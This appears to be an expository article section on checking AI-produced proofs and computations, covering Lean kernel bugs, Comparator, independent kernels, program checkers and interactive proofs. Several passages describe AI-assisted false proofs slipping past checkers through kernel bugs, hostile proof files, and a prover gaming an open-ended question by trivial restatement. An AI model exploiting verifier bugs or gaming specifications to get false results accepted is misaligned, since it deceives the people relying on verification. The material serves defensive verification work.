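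No one can prove that Lean's rules are free of contradiction without assuming something else. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Broekhoff (2025) explains in *Don't trust, verify* that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent with the added assumption that certain very large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist. Set theorists have studied that assumption for decades without finding a contradiction, so a programming error in a checker is a more realistic worry.

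### When the checker is wrong

On 22 and 28 July 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for two bugs in the kernel. Each bug had allowed a malicious program to get a proof of "False" accepted, and since a contradiction implies every statement, the program could then have proved anything. Patrick Hulin had found the first bug with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July, a malicious program could exploit that bug only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, where it had cruder ways to cheat anyway.

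The second was more serious. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" with no gaps marked "sorry". Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, although nanoda did not share the kernel's bug.

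The disproof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. skybrian quotes the developers' account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Another user had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was released a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", and the developers posted a fix an hour after the Lean bug was reported. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report.

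A second checker made cheating harder because the prover had to find two bugs, but only people running the latest nanoda would have caught the false proof. Adding lean4lean would not have helped, since its code for the relevant feature was adapted from the official kernel and contained the same bug. Mathematicians had an obvious reason to examine this proof, because few of them expect the Collatz conjecture to be false. A false proof of something they believed would attract less suspicion, and an exploit a few lines long would be very hard to spot among 17 million lines.

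Lean's later release notes describe another bogus proof that both the official kernel and nanoda accepted, though the developers believed that lean4lean would have rejected it. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a fault outside the kernel could also make Lean display check marks beside a false proof. De Moura's *Who Watches the Provers?* (March 2026) discusses kernel bugs in Rocq, an older proof assistant. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a response to the Collatz case, says that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

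These bugs matter more when the prover is an AI model rewarded for accepted proofs, because people who formalise their own work don't want to get an invalid proof past the kernel and are unlikely to trigger a bug by accident.

### Comparator and the independent kernels

A Lean file is also a program, and it can run code on the user's computer while Lean compiles it. A hostile file could therefore tamper with the checking before the kernel sees any proof. Lean's *Comparator* is a tool built for such files, originally for AI mathematics competitions. The user writes a "challenge" file that contains the statement and a gap where the proof should go. The prover supplies a "solution" file with the same statement and a proof. Comparator then works in four stages:

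1. It compiles each file in a sandbox, which limits what the file's code can change, and exports the result as plain data that can no longer run.
2. It confirms that the statement is the same in both files, along with every definition that the statement uses.
3. It confirms that the proof uses only the axioms the user has permitted.
4. It passes the exported proof to Lean's kernel and, if the user wishes, to nanoda as well.

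The second stage prevents a prover from passing off an easy claim as a famous theorem by keeping the theorem's wording but redefining one of its terms.

Comparator's documentation also states what the user has to assume. The challenge file and everything it imports must be trustworthy, and the user must not have compiled the solution beforehand, since that could have altered the challenge. The sandbox must be secure, and at least one of the kernels must be correct. The Collatz disproof violated this last assumption. Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026 acknowledge that the bug worked even against Comparator, and advise people who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda too.

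Lean's developers responded by putting more work into independent checkers. Anyone can write a kernel and submit it to a public comparison, the Lean Kernel Arena. When two kernels disagree, the disagreement exposes a bug that would not show up in either alone (Lean's developers, 2026). In late November 2026 the arena listed 36 versions of checkers, in languages from Rust to COBOL, and tested them on 97 invalid proofs. Nine versions accepted at least one invalid proof. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean rejected all 97. Lean4lean also rejected seven valid proofs, including one for the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations of fluid flow, so a rejection from a single checker does not show that a proof is wrong. The invalid proofs mostly test for known kinds of error, so a perfect score cannot rule out a new kind.

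Two checkers used on the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, each come with a formal proof that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, which is a stronger assurance than test results. In the Arena they rejected 94 of the invalid proofs and declined to judge the other three. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran them, the official kernel and other checkers on an exported copy of the Riemann proof that could not run any code. To get a false proof past all of them, Claude would have had to find a separate flaw in each checker, or one that they all shared. The chance of this is smaller than any single checker's error rate, but no one can calculate it by multiplying those rates, because programmers who work separately sometimes make the same mistake. Sutherland put the chance that something was wrong at approximately zero.

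### Is it circular to check one program with another?

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* raises the worry that one computer is just checking another's work. It replies that AI models are statistical, whereas Lean's kernel checks proofs by strictly applying fixed rules, and that different people have written versions of the kernel in different programming languages.

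Accepting Claude's proof because the kernel accepts it is not circular, since the kernel's verdict does not depend on Claude reasoning well. It would be circular if Claude had also written the only checker and no one had examined it.

The kernel is also a program, so its correctness needs evidence, and if that evidence comes from a second program, the second program needs evidence as well. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, asks whether anyone can provably verify an automated prover's claims. *A self-verifying theorem prover* describes one way to end this chain. It starts with a checker that accepts only the most basic steps and is simple enough that people can confirm it is sound by reading it. That checker verifies a proof that a more capable checker is sound, and the process repeats up to an eleventh level that resembles a practical theorem prover, so people have to judge only the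 first checker for themselves.

Con-leche is written in Lean, and a Lean kernel normally checks proofs about Lean programs, so a kernel bug could in principle have let through a false guarantee about con-leche. Even then, an invalid Riemann proof would pass only if con-leche also had a flaw that the proof happened to exploit.

Proving a result again in a second proof assistant gives a more independent check than running a second Lean kernel, because both the logic and the software differ. In July 2026 Alpöge announced an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed, and credited the model Claude Fable with work leading to it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified it in Isabelle/HOL on the day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). The counterexample is short enough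 to restate in another system, but translating 17 million lines would be far harder.

### When the statement is wrong

Xataka lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out on 12 November 2026, a week before the Riemann announcement, for any proof "verified in Lean": whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Software can check the second and third, and independent kernels help with the fourth. The first requires someone who knows what the statement was supposed to mean.

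Small slips can change a statement completely. By Fermat's Last Theorem, xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If a translator forgets the word "positive", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a solution, and the kernel will accept a one-line "disproof" of Fermat. The opposite error, giving a theorem conditions that contradict each other, is harder to notice. The theorem is then true only because no case meets all its conditions.

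For the Riemann hypothesis, the crucial definition fits on one line. Mathlib's version amounts to this:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The negative even numbers are the known family of exceptions. The condition s ≠ 1 is needed because functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns zeta a stand-in value at 1, where the true function has none. The line also depends on Mathlib's definition of zeta. When the real part of s is greater than 1, zeta is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to the other points by a method that can give only one answer. Mathlib contains proofs that its function equals this sum in that region and is differentiable everywhere except at 1, and zeta is the only function with both properties.

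Loeffler and Stoll, not Alpöge, wrote this definition. They had published a formal statement of the hypothesis the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), as part of their work on Mathlib. Two comparison tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was identical to Mathlib's. Sutherland also tested whether the proof yielded other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which makes an unnoticed error in one definition less likely. People now had to check only one line and a few well-studied definitions, rather than 17 million lines.

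Less famous claims seldom get this attention. In May 2025, González (2025) told Lean users in *MENTA v6* about a complete formal proof, with no "sorry", that a certain condition was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Five minutes later, a reviewer pointed to a line commented as a stub for the zeta function. A kernel accepts any well-formed definition, including a placeholder with the wrong meaning.

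In 2025 Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh measured how often such mismatches occur in miniF2F, a widely used test of theorem proving that draws largely on school competitions. The English and Lean versions differed for more than half of the problems, in some cases because the Lean version was simpler. When AI models had to translate each problem themselves and then prove it, the best combination of models succeeded on about 36%, and on 70% after the researchers corrected both versions. Zhu and Xu found the same kind of mismatch when models stated optimisation problems for a solver.

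Some questions leave part of the statement for the prover to fill in. A user who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true might ask for an answer X and a proof that the conjecture is equivalent to X, hoping that X will be "true" or "false". The prover can instead set X to the conjecture itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator accepts this, so its documentation says that someone or something else must always check such answers.

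Even experts can disagree over which statement a proof was supposed to establish. OpenAI's September 2026 proof for the Navier–Stokes equations showed that a fluid can reach infinite speed when a smooth outside force acts on it. De Moura says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that the proof passed checkers that members of the Lean community had built themselves. Mathematicians still debated whether it answered the original question. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* observed that everything else depended on whether the Clay Institute's formulation covered the case with a force. Lean could not settle this, since both sides accepted the theorem.

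Auditors can make a statement easier to judge by taking definitions from an established library, proving simple facts that should follow from any new definitions, and trying to prove the statement's opposite to see whether a mistake has made it false. For larger projects, mathematicians draw up a "blueprint", which *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes as a map of every formal statement and how each depends on the others. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) suggests leaving the answer to the verifier and the question to the human. This works best where the question is short and its terms are long established, as with the Riemann hypothesis. Philipp's verified solver checkers needed thousands of lines of specification, which is much more for a person to get right.

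A software specification can also be correct but leave out something important. The compression library lean-zip comes with a Lean proof that decompressing a compressed file restores the original, for any file under a gigabyte. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes a Claude agent later running more than 105 million automated tests on the library. According to a passage quoted on Hacker News, the agent found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was a memory error in the C++ code that runs Lean programs, which is part of the trusted base. The other let an attacker make the program stop working, which no theorem in the library had ruled out.

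## How can an answer be checked when the solver offers no proof?

Lean's kernel can check a theorem only if someone supplies a proof, but many programs return just an answer. For example, a company that rents a server to multiply two large tables of numbers gets back a third table without a proof that it is right. For some problems, the verifier can still catch a wrong answer with a known probability, either by testing it with random numbers or by running the same untrusted program on other inputs.

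### Freivalds' test

A matrix is a table of numbers. To find the entry in row i and column j of the product AB, one multiplies the numbers in row i of A by those in column j of B, pair by pair, and adds the results. If A and B each have n rows and n columns, computing the whole product this way takes n³ multiplications.

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a claimed product C without computing AB. Once C has arrived, the verifier does the following:

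1. It tosses a coin n times to fill a vector r with n entries, each 0 or 1.
2. It multiplies B by r, and then multiplies A by the result.
3. It multiplies C by r, and accepts if this gives the same vector as step 2.

A correct product always passes, because A(Br) = (AB)r. For an example with a wrong product, let A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8], where semicolons separate rows. The true product is [19 22; 43 50], but suppose the prover sends C = [19 22; 44 49].

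- With r = (1, 0), Br is (5, 7) and A(Br) is (19, 43), but Cr is (19, 44). The verifier rejects.
- With r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93). Cr is also (41, 93), because the two errors in the second row cancel, so the verifier accepts.

Of the other two vectors, (0, 1) catches the error and (0, 0) misses it, so this wrong product escapes with probability exactly 1/2.

The check catches a wrong product of any size with probability at least 1/2. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is then d × rⱼ + s, where s depends only on the other coin tosses. This entry equals s if rⱼ is 0 and s + d if rⱼ is 1. These values differ, so at most one of them is 0, and at least one of the two equally likely values of rⱼ exposes the error. Running the check 20 times with fresh vectors reduces the soundness error to less than one in a million.

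This holds against every prover, as long as the prover must send C before it can know r. A prover that knew the verifier would use (1, 1) could send the wrong matrix above and always get it accepted.

### How much the test saves

Step 2 multiplies a matrix by a vector twice and step 3 does so once, and each multiplication takes about n² operations. For matrices with 2,048 rows and columns, Dumas reports 0.65 seconds to compute the product and 0.01 seconds to check it. A general protocol that can verify many other kinds of computation took the server 18.23 seconds and the client 2.89 seconds, so the client would have saved time by multiplying the matrices itself.

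Until November 2026, no one could rule out a multiplication algorithm almost as fast as the check. The best lower bounds were constant multiples of n², such as 2.5n², and many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2. OpenAI then proved that it is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the upper bound from October and the new lower bound. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm whose operation count comes as close to n^(9/4) as one likes. In theory, then, multiplication takes about n^(1/4) times as many operations as the check, which is only 10 times as many when n is 10,000. Programs in everyday use are much further from the theoretical limit, so the check saves more in practice.

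OpenAI's paper also gives a lower bound for each size: multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. The Lean proof covers only the exponent. If the verifier draws each entry of r from the whole numbers 0 to 999,999 instead of tossing a coin, then by the same argument at most one of the million values of rⱼ can hide the error, so a single run has a soundness error of at most one in a million. The run uses 3n² multiplications, which is fewer than the lower bound for multiplying the matrices whenever n is above 1,296.

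The test also works inside longer computations. If an algorithm consists mainly of matrix products, the solver can record each product, and the verifier can rerun the algorithm, quickly checking each recorded product instead of recomputing it. In *Proof-of-work protocols for AI-generated solutions in mathematics*, Kaltofen proposes this for an AI solver that computes the determinant of a very large matrix, a single number that is 0 exactly when the matrix has no inverse. The record takes roughly n² bits. Kaltofen notes that evidence of roughly n bits is possible, but its basic form requires the verifier to question the solver. The paper includes no experiments on AI models.

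### Program checkers

Freivalds' test relies on a convenient piece of algebra. Manuel Blum proposed a more general approach, in which the verifier tests one output of a program by running the program on other inputs. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, reproduce Blum's original definition. Let π be a problem, with π(x) the correct answer for input x, and let P be any program that stops on every input. A program checker for π receives x and a number k, may run P on any inputs it chooses, and must meet two conditions:

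- If P gives the correct answer on every input, the checker accepts P(x) with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
- If P(x) is wrong, the checker rejects with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

If P(x) is right but P is wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject the answer. A rejection therefore means that P has an error somewhere, but not necessarily in the answer the user asked about.

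Kompella and Adleman also require a useful checker to run much faster than any program that solves the problem, not counting the time P spends on the checker's questions. With that time included, a checker that asks thousands of questions can use far more computing time than it took to produce the answer. But it tests the whole computation, so it can also catch faults in the processor and operating system that ran P.

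*A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) notes that program checking uses only the inputs and outputs of the program P, so a verifier could apply it to an AI model without seeing the model's weights. According to the same paper, there doesn't seem to be a checker for deciding whether a formula is satisfiable when the formula is so long that the input is a small circuit describing it.

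### Checking a yes or no about two networks

Blum and Sampath Kannan designed a checker for programs that decide whether two networks of points and lines are isomorphic, meaning that relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose a solver P takes two networks, G and H, and answers only "yes" or "no". The relabelling would certify a "yes", but P does not supply it, and no known type of short certificate covers every "no".

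If P answers "yes", the checker uses P to find the relabelling. It marks a point u in G by attaching a distinctive shape to it, attaches the same shape to a point v in H, and asks P whether the marked networks are isomorphic. If P answers "no", the checker tries another v. If P answers "yes", the checker keeps that pair and moves on to the next point of G, using a different shape. For networks with 50 points, this takes at most 1,275 questions. The search ends either with a complete relabelling, which the checker tests line by line, or with a contradiction, because P has answered that the networks are isomorphic but has also answered "no" to every possible match for some point. If the original "yes" was wrong, no relabelling exists and the checker is certain to reject it.

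If P answers "no", the checker tosses a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the labels of the chosen network at random, and asks P whether the result is isomorphic to G. If G and H are not isomorphic, a correct program answers "yes" exactly when the checker chose G. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of G looks just like a shuffled copy of H, so P has no information about which one the checker chose and gives the expected answer with probability 1/2. The chance that it does so 100 times in a row is 1/2¹⁰⁰, about 1 in 10³⁰.

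The definition guarantees acceptance only for a program that is right on every input, and no language model is. A model that erred independently on 1% of these questions would fail at least one of the 100 rounds 63% of the time, even when its original "no" was correct. The checker can easily allow for this by accepting if P gives the expected answer in at least 75 rounds, which the model would almost always do. The chance of reaching 75 by guessing is about 1 in 3.5 million, so the checker is still sound. The search for a relabelling is harder to adapt, because one wrong answer can misdirect the rest of the search.

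### Recovering the right answer from a faulty program

Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld went further in 1990 and showed that, for some problems, a program that is usually right can be turned into one that is almost certainly right on every input. Let f(x) = 7x mod 97, the remainder when 7x is divided by 97, for x from 0 to 96. Then f(20) = 43, since 140 = 97 + 43. Suppose a program P is meant to compute f but gives the wrong value at 20. Running P on 20 again would produce the same error.

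The function has a useful property, though: f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), with all sums taken mod 97. A self-corrector picks r at random, runs P on r and on 20 + r, and subtracts. If r is 50, a correct P returns P(70) = 5 and P(50) = 59, and

P(70) − P(50) = 5 − 59 = −54, which is 43 mod 97.

The corrector has found f(20) without running P on 20.

Now suppose P is wrong on at most 5% of inputs. The number r is equally likely to be any input, and so is 20 + r mod 97. P's answer on each is therefore wrong with probability at most 5%, and the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10%. The corrector can reduce this error by repeating the process, because each repetition gives P new random inputs. If it runs 11 times and takes the most common result, it returns a wrong answer less than once in 3,000 times. This bound holds for every x, including those on which P itself always fails.

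Someone still has to establish that P is wrong on at most 5% of inputs. They could test all 97 inputs, but the method also has to work when there are 10³⁰. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's self-tester picks x and y at random and checks whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). Their analysis implies that if P fails less than 2.5% of such tests, it agrees with some additive function, cx mod 97 for some constant c, on at least 95% of inputs. A program that fails 2.5% or more of the tests has less than a 1% chance of passing 182 in a row.

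These tests don't determine which additive function P computes. A program that returns 8x mod 97 passes them all but is wrong on every input except 0. The tester therefore also checks, for random x, that P(x + 1) − P(x) = 7, which that program always fails. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains that both the tester and the corrector can reach any level of confidence short of certainty.

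Kompella and Adleman use a similar random shift to check powers such as aᵇ mod m, the central calculation in RSA encryption. If P is right for most exponents, the checker can pick a random exponent r and test whether P's values for aᵇ and aʳ multiply to its value for aᵇ⁺ʳ. To establish that P is right for most exponents, the checker starts with very short ones and uses P's answers to move on to exponents twice as long, so it can get from one binary digit to 2,048 in eleven doublings.

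For long enough exponents, this is much faster than computing the power, since the number of multiplications grows with the logarithm of the exponent's length rather than the length itself. For a 2,048-bit exponent it is slower, because the checker repeats its tests many times at every level. With k = 10, which gives a soundness error of about one in a thousand, it needs roughly 16,000 multiplications, compared with at most about 4,100 for computing the power directly. It also has to run P thousands of times. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld found checkers whose number of runs does not grow with the exponent, but these require the prime factors of m, which are secret in RSA.

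### The assumption that the program stays fixed

Program checkers and self-correctors treat P as a fixed function. P's errors may follow any pattern, even one an opponent designed, but its answer to every possible input must be fixed before the verifier draws its random numbers. An answer must not depend on what the verifier asked earlier.

Suppose instead that P returns 7x mod 97 during testing and 8x mod 97 afterwards. It passes the self-tester, but the corrector then receives 75 for P(70) and 12 for P(50), and computes f(20) as 63. Every repetition gives the same wrong answer.

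Freivalds' test never runs the program again, so it does not need the assumption that the program's answers are independent of earlier questions. The network checker does not need it either, because even a P that has a record of every earlier question cannot determine the result of the next coin toss. Self-correction and Kompella and Adleman's checker do need the assumption. A language model comes close to meeting it only if each question is sent to a separate run with the same weights and settings, since each reply in a single conversation can depend on all the earlier ones. Interactive proofs work without the assumption, even when the prover adapts its answers to earlier questions.

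Self-correction also needs a way to disguise the question. If a user interested in 20 gives the program 50 in one run and 70 in another, neither input reveals the 20. A matrix product AB can be disguised similarly by writing it in terms of four products of random matrices. But no one knows how to replace a question about a particular contract with questions about random contracts whose answers would settle the original one.

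### When answers only have to agree

For questions without such a structure, testers can still look for contradictions between related answers. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, a method that T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998 for programs whose correct output nobody knows. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. For example, a model's answer should stay the same when the tester rewords the question, and the probabilities it gives for a bill passing and failing should add up to 1.

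In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr checked AI models for contradictory answers on tasks where people cannot easily judge whether an answer is right. They found that a chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and that GPT-4 sometimes forecast sports records that got worse over time. A record cannot get worse, so at least one forecast in each such series had to be wrong, though the contradiction did not show which one.

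An absence of contradictions is much weaker evidence. Imagine a model that overstates every distance between two cities by 10%. It gives the same distance from Paris to Rome as from Rome to Paris. Its answers in miles match its answers in kilometres, and a detour through a third city never comes out shorter than the direct route. The model passes all these tests even though every answer is wrong, so the tests have a soundness error of 1. They are complete, because a solver that was always right would also pass.

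One accurately measured distance would expose this model's error, just as the difference of 7 exposed the program that computed 8x. But Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proved that a program that passes their addition test is close to some function cx, so they only had to find c. No such theorem limits the ways a language model's consistent answers can be wrong.

A more recent approach learns its checks from examples. For *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) took GPT-4.1 answers that benchmarks had already marked right or wrong and had another language model write short Python functions to tell them apart. Over 20 rounds, the model saw examples of wrong answers its functions accepted and right answers they rejected, and revised the functions. Each final set contained one to six functions. The researchers scored the sets by F1, a measure out of 100 that falls when a test accepts wrong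 answers or rejects right ones. The best set scored 80.1 on competition mathematics, 79.6 on programming, 81.5 on following instructions and 96.4 on tasks that require a model to call other software. The researchers tuned the search for each task and reported the best run, which inflates these figures somewhat.

Models that could call the checks while answering also gained up to 17 percentage points in accuracy. But the checks have only an average-case guarantee. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka applied the same checks to answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, their score fell from 96.4 to 74.3, and the score for a set of checks that GPT-5.4 had written for the same tasks fell from 85.1 to 49.7. The scores fell even though neither model was trying to get wrong answers past the checks.

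## What does questioning the solver add?

Checks learned from examples, such as AutoPyVerifier's, can fail on answers from an unfamiliar model, even one that isn't trying to deceive anyone. An interactive proof is a dialogue between a verifier and a solver, called the prover, designed to work even if the prover is trying to deceive the verifier. The prover may have unlimited computing power, know the verifier's entire program and adapt each reply to the dialogue so far. But it cannot predict the verifier's random choices, and this lets the verifier check many claims for which no one knows a short certificate.

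### Two networks and a secret coin

One such claim is that two networks are not isomorphic. To prove it by trial and error, a prover would have to rule out all n! ways of relabelling n points, or about 3 × 10⁶⁴ when n is 50. The shortest conventional proof is shorter than the rough n! that Paradise gives in *Interactive Proofs for LLM answer verification*, because a record of a faster algorithm's steps would also be a proof. Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz (2026), in *Deterministic n^O(log n) Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions*, describe an algorithm that takes at most about n^(c log n) steps for some constant c, which still grows faster than any fixed power of n. *Geometric Complexity Theory and Graph Isomorphism* (2026) counts graph isomorphism among the few problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm that no one has shown to be NP-complete, meaning at least as hard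 as everything else in NP.

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, found a short dialogue that settles the question. Blum and Kannan's network checker uses essentially the same test when a program answers "no". In each round, the verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two networks, renumbers its points at random, sends the result to the prover and asks which network it came from. For example, let G be a hexagon and H a pair of separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, with two lines at every point.

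Suppose the verifier sends the lines 1–4, 4–6, 6–1, 2–3, 3–5 and 5–2. The prover follows the lines from point 1, returns to it after three steps, and answers "H". If H had been a second hexagon with different numbering, the list would not have shown which graph it came from, and even a prover with unlimited computing power could only have guessed.

The verifier follows the same steps for networks that, unlike a hexagon and two triangles, it cannot tell apart. It knows the right answer to each question because it made the choice itself. Paradise compares the verifier to a colour-blind person, Bob, who wants to know whether a page has two colours. Bob secretly either turns the page upside down or leaves it alone, then asks a friend which he did. If the friend is right 100 times in a row, Bob can be confident that the colours differ, though he still can't see the difference.

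Unlike a certificate, this evidence convinces only Bob, because he could have written both the list of coin tosses and the matching list of answers himself.

### The class IP

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, turned such dialogues into a formal definition, which they had first presented in 1985. The verifier V can toss coins, and its total running time must stay below some polynomial in the length of the input x. This also limits the number and length of the messages it can exchange. The prover has no limit on its computing time. A yes/no question belongs to the class IP, short for "interactive polynomial time", if some verifier V and honest prover P* meet two conditions for every x:

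- If the correct answer is yes, Pr[V accepts x after talking to P*] ≥ 2/3.
- If the correct answer is no, Pr[V accepts x after talking to P] ≤ 1/3 for every prover P.

The original definition requires much smaller error probabilities, but it defines the same class, because a verifier can repeat the dialogue and take the majority result. After 101 repetitions, both error probabilities are below 1 in 250. In the dialogue about the two networks, an honest prover always succeeds, which is better than the first condition requires.

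If the verifier tossed no coins, IP would equal NP, because the whole conversation could serve as a certificate. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff point out that the verifier doesn't need to trust the prover or know its program, as long as it trusts the randomness of its own coin tosses. The source of those tosses is therefore part of the trusted base.

### Must the coins be secret?

László Babai independently proposed a stricter kind of dialogue, named after King Arthur and the wizard Merlin. Arthur, the verifier, may send only the results of his coin tosses, so Merlin, the prover, sees all of them. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that any question with an interactive proof also has one in which the verifier's coin tosses are public. The public proof may need a different dialogue, because a prover that saw the coin in the dialogue above would pass every round.

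For the two networks, the public version works by counting. There are 60 ways to draw a hexagon on six numbered points, but only 10 ways to draw two triangles, because the triangles have 72 symmetries and the hexagon has 12. If we pair every drawing with each of its symmetries, each shape gives 720 pairs (60 × 12 or 10 × 72). So there are 1,440 pairs in total if G and H have different shapes, but 720 if they have the same shape.

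The verifier can test whether there are 1,440 pairs or 720 without listing them. It announces a suitably random rule that gives each possible pair a number from 1 to 2,880, and a random target number. The prover then has to show a pair with that number and a relabelling that proves the drawing came from G or H. The prover can do this with probability at least 3/8 if there are 1,440 pairs, but at most 1/4 if there are 720. Over many repetitions, the verifier can tell these rates apart. The verifier can reveal all its random choices because the prover cannot change the number of pairs after hearing the target.

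### Proofs that reveal nothing else

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff wanted to study how much a proof reveals. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true (Vadhan, *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge*, 2007). Suppose a prover wants to show that it can colour the points of a network with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour, without revealing the colouring. It swaps the three colours around at random, locks each point's colour with encryption that it can open in only one way, and sends the locked colours. The verifier picks a line at random, and the prover unlocks the points at its two ends. If the network has m lines and no valid colouring exists, each round exposes the prover with probability at least 1/m, and the chance that it goes undetected for m² rounds is at most e⁻ᵐ. An honest prover reveals only two different random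 colours per round, which the verifier could have generated itself. The formal definition builds on this idea by requiring that, for any efficient verifier, even one that breaks the rules, an efficient program without access to the prover can produce conversations that look just like the real ones. Every question in NP can be rewritten as a colouring question, so Goldreich and colleagues could show that every claim in NP has a zero-knowledge proof if secure encryption exists. Gozon and Tian give the example of an auctioneer who proves which bid won without revealing any of the bids.

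### The sumcheck protocol

The most useful interactive proof is a method for checking long sums. It works with polynomials modulo a prime, here 97, so every result is a remainder from 0 to 96. Let

g(x, y) = 2x + xy

and suppose the prover claims to know the sum of g over the four inputs in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The true sum is

g(0, 0) + g(0, 1) + g(1, 0) + g(1, 1) = 0 + 0 + 2 + 3 = 5.

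With an honest prover, the dialogue goes as follows:

1. The prover claims that the sum is 5. It adds up the two values of y but leaves x as a variable X, and sends the polynomial q₁(X) = g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 2X + 3X = 5X.
2. The verifier checks that q₁ has degree at most 1 and that q₁(0) + q₁(1) = 0 + 5 = 5. It then picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 10, and sends it to the prover. Since q₁(10) = 50, the prover now has to show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 50.
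3. The prover sends q₂(Y) = g(10, Y) = 20 + 10Y.
4. The verifier checks that q₂ has degree at most 1 and that q₂(0) + q₂(1) = 20 + 30 = 50. It picks another random number, say 7, and calculates q₂(7) = 90.
5. The verifier calculates g(10, 7) = 20 + 70 = 90 for itself. The two values match, so it accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 6. It cannot send 5X, because 0 + 5 is not 6. It has to send another polynomial of degree at most 1 whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, such as 1 + 4X. Two different polynomials of degree at most 1 agree at no more than one of the 97 possible values, and these two agree only at X = 1. If the verifier picks 1, the prover can succeed by telling the truth from then on. If the verifier picks 10, the prover is committed to 1 + 40 = 41, but the true value is 50.

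In the next round, the prover needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 41. The true polynomial, 20 + 10Y, adds up to 50, so the prover again has to send a different one, such as 20 + Y. This agrees with the true polynomial only at Y = 0. When the verifier picks Y = 7, it calculates 20 + 7 = 27 from the prover's polynomial but 90 from g, and rejects.

A cheating prover therefore needs the verifier to pick one particular number in at least one of the two rounds. Each round gives it a chance of at most 1/97, so

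Pr[the verifier accepts 6] ≤ 1/97 + 1/97 = 2/97,

or about 2.1%. The same reasoning covers every false sum and every strategy. The best possible strategy succeeds with probability 1/97 + (96/97)(1/97), which is only slightly less than the bound.

The order of the messages matters because if the prover knew in advance that the first random number would be 10, it could send 72 + 56X. The values at 0 and 1 are 72 and 128, which add up to 200, or 6 modulo 97. The value at 10 is 632, or 50 modulo 97, which is the true value. The prover could then answer honestly and get the false sum accepted every time.

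The limit on the degree matters too. Without it, the prover could send a polynomial of degree 96 that equals 5X everywhere except at 0, where its value is 1. The values at 0 and 1 would add up to 6, and the verifier would notice the difference only if it picked 0.

For a polynomial g with n variables, each with degree at most d, and a prime p, the soundness error is at most nd/p. With 100 variables of degree at most 3 and the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, it is less than 1 in 10¹⁵. The sum has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, terms, but the verifier reads only 100 short polynomials and evaluates g once.

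Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, proved the protocol's completeness and soundness in Isabelle/HOL. Their theorem uses the total degree of g, which is 2 because of the term xy, so its bound for this example is 4/97. They note that using the degree in each variable separately gives a tighter bound, here 2/97. A machine-checked proof is valuable here because published work on related proof systems had contained serious mistakes. One analysis understated a cheater's chance of success, and another system, whose flaw affected the cryptocurrency Zcash, was insecure because its public setup contained extra information.

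### From logic to polynomials

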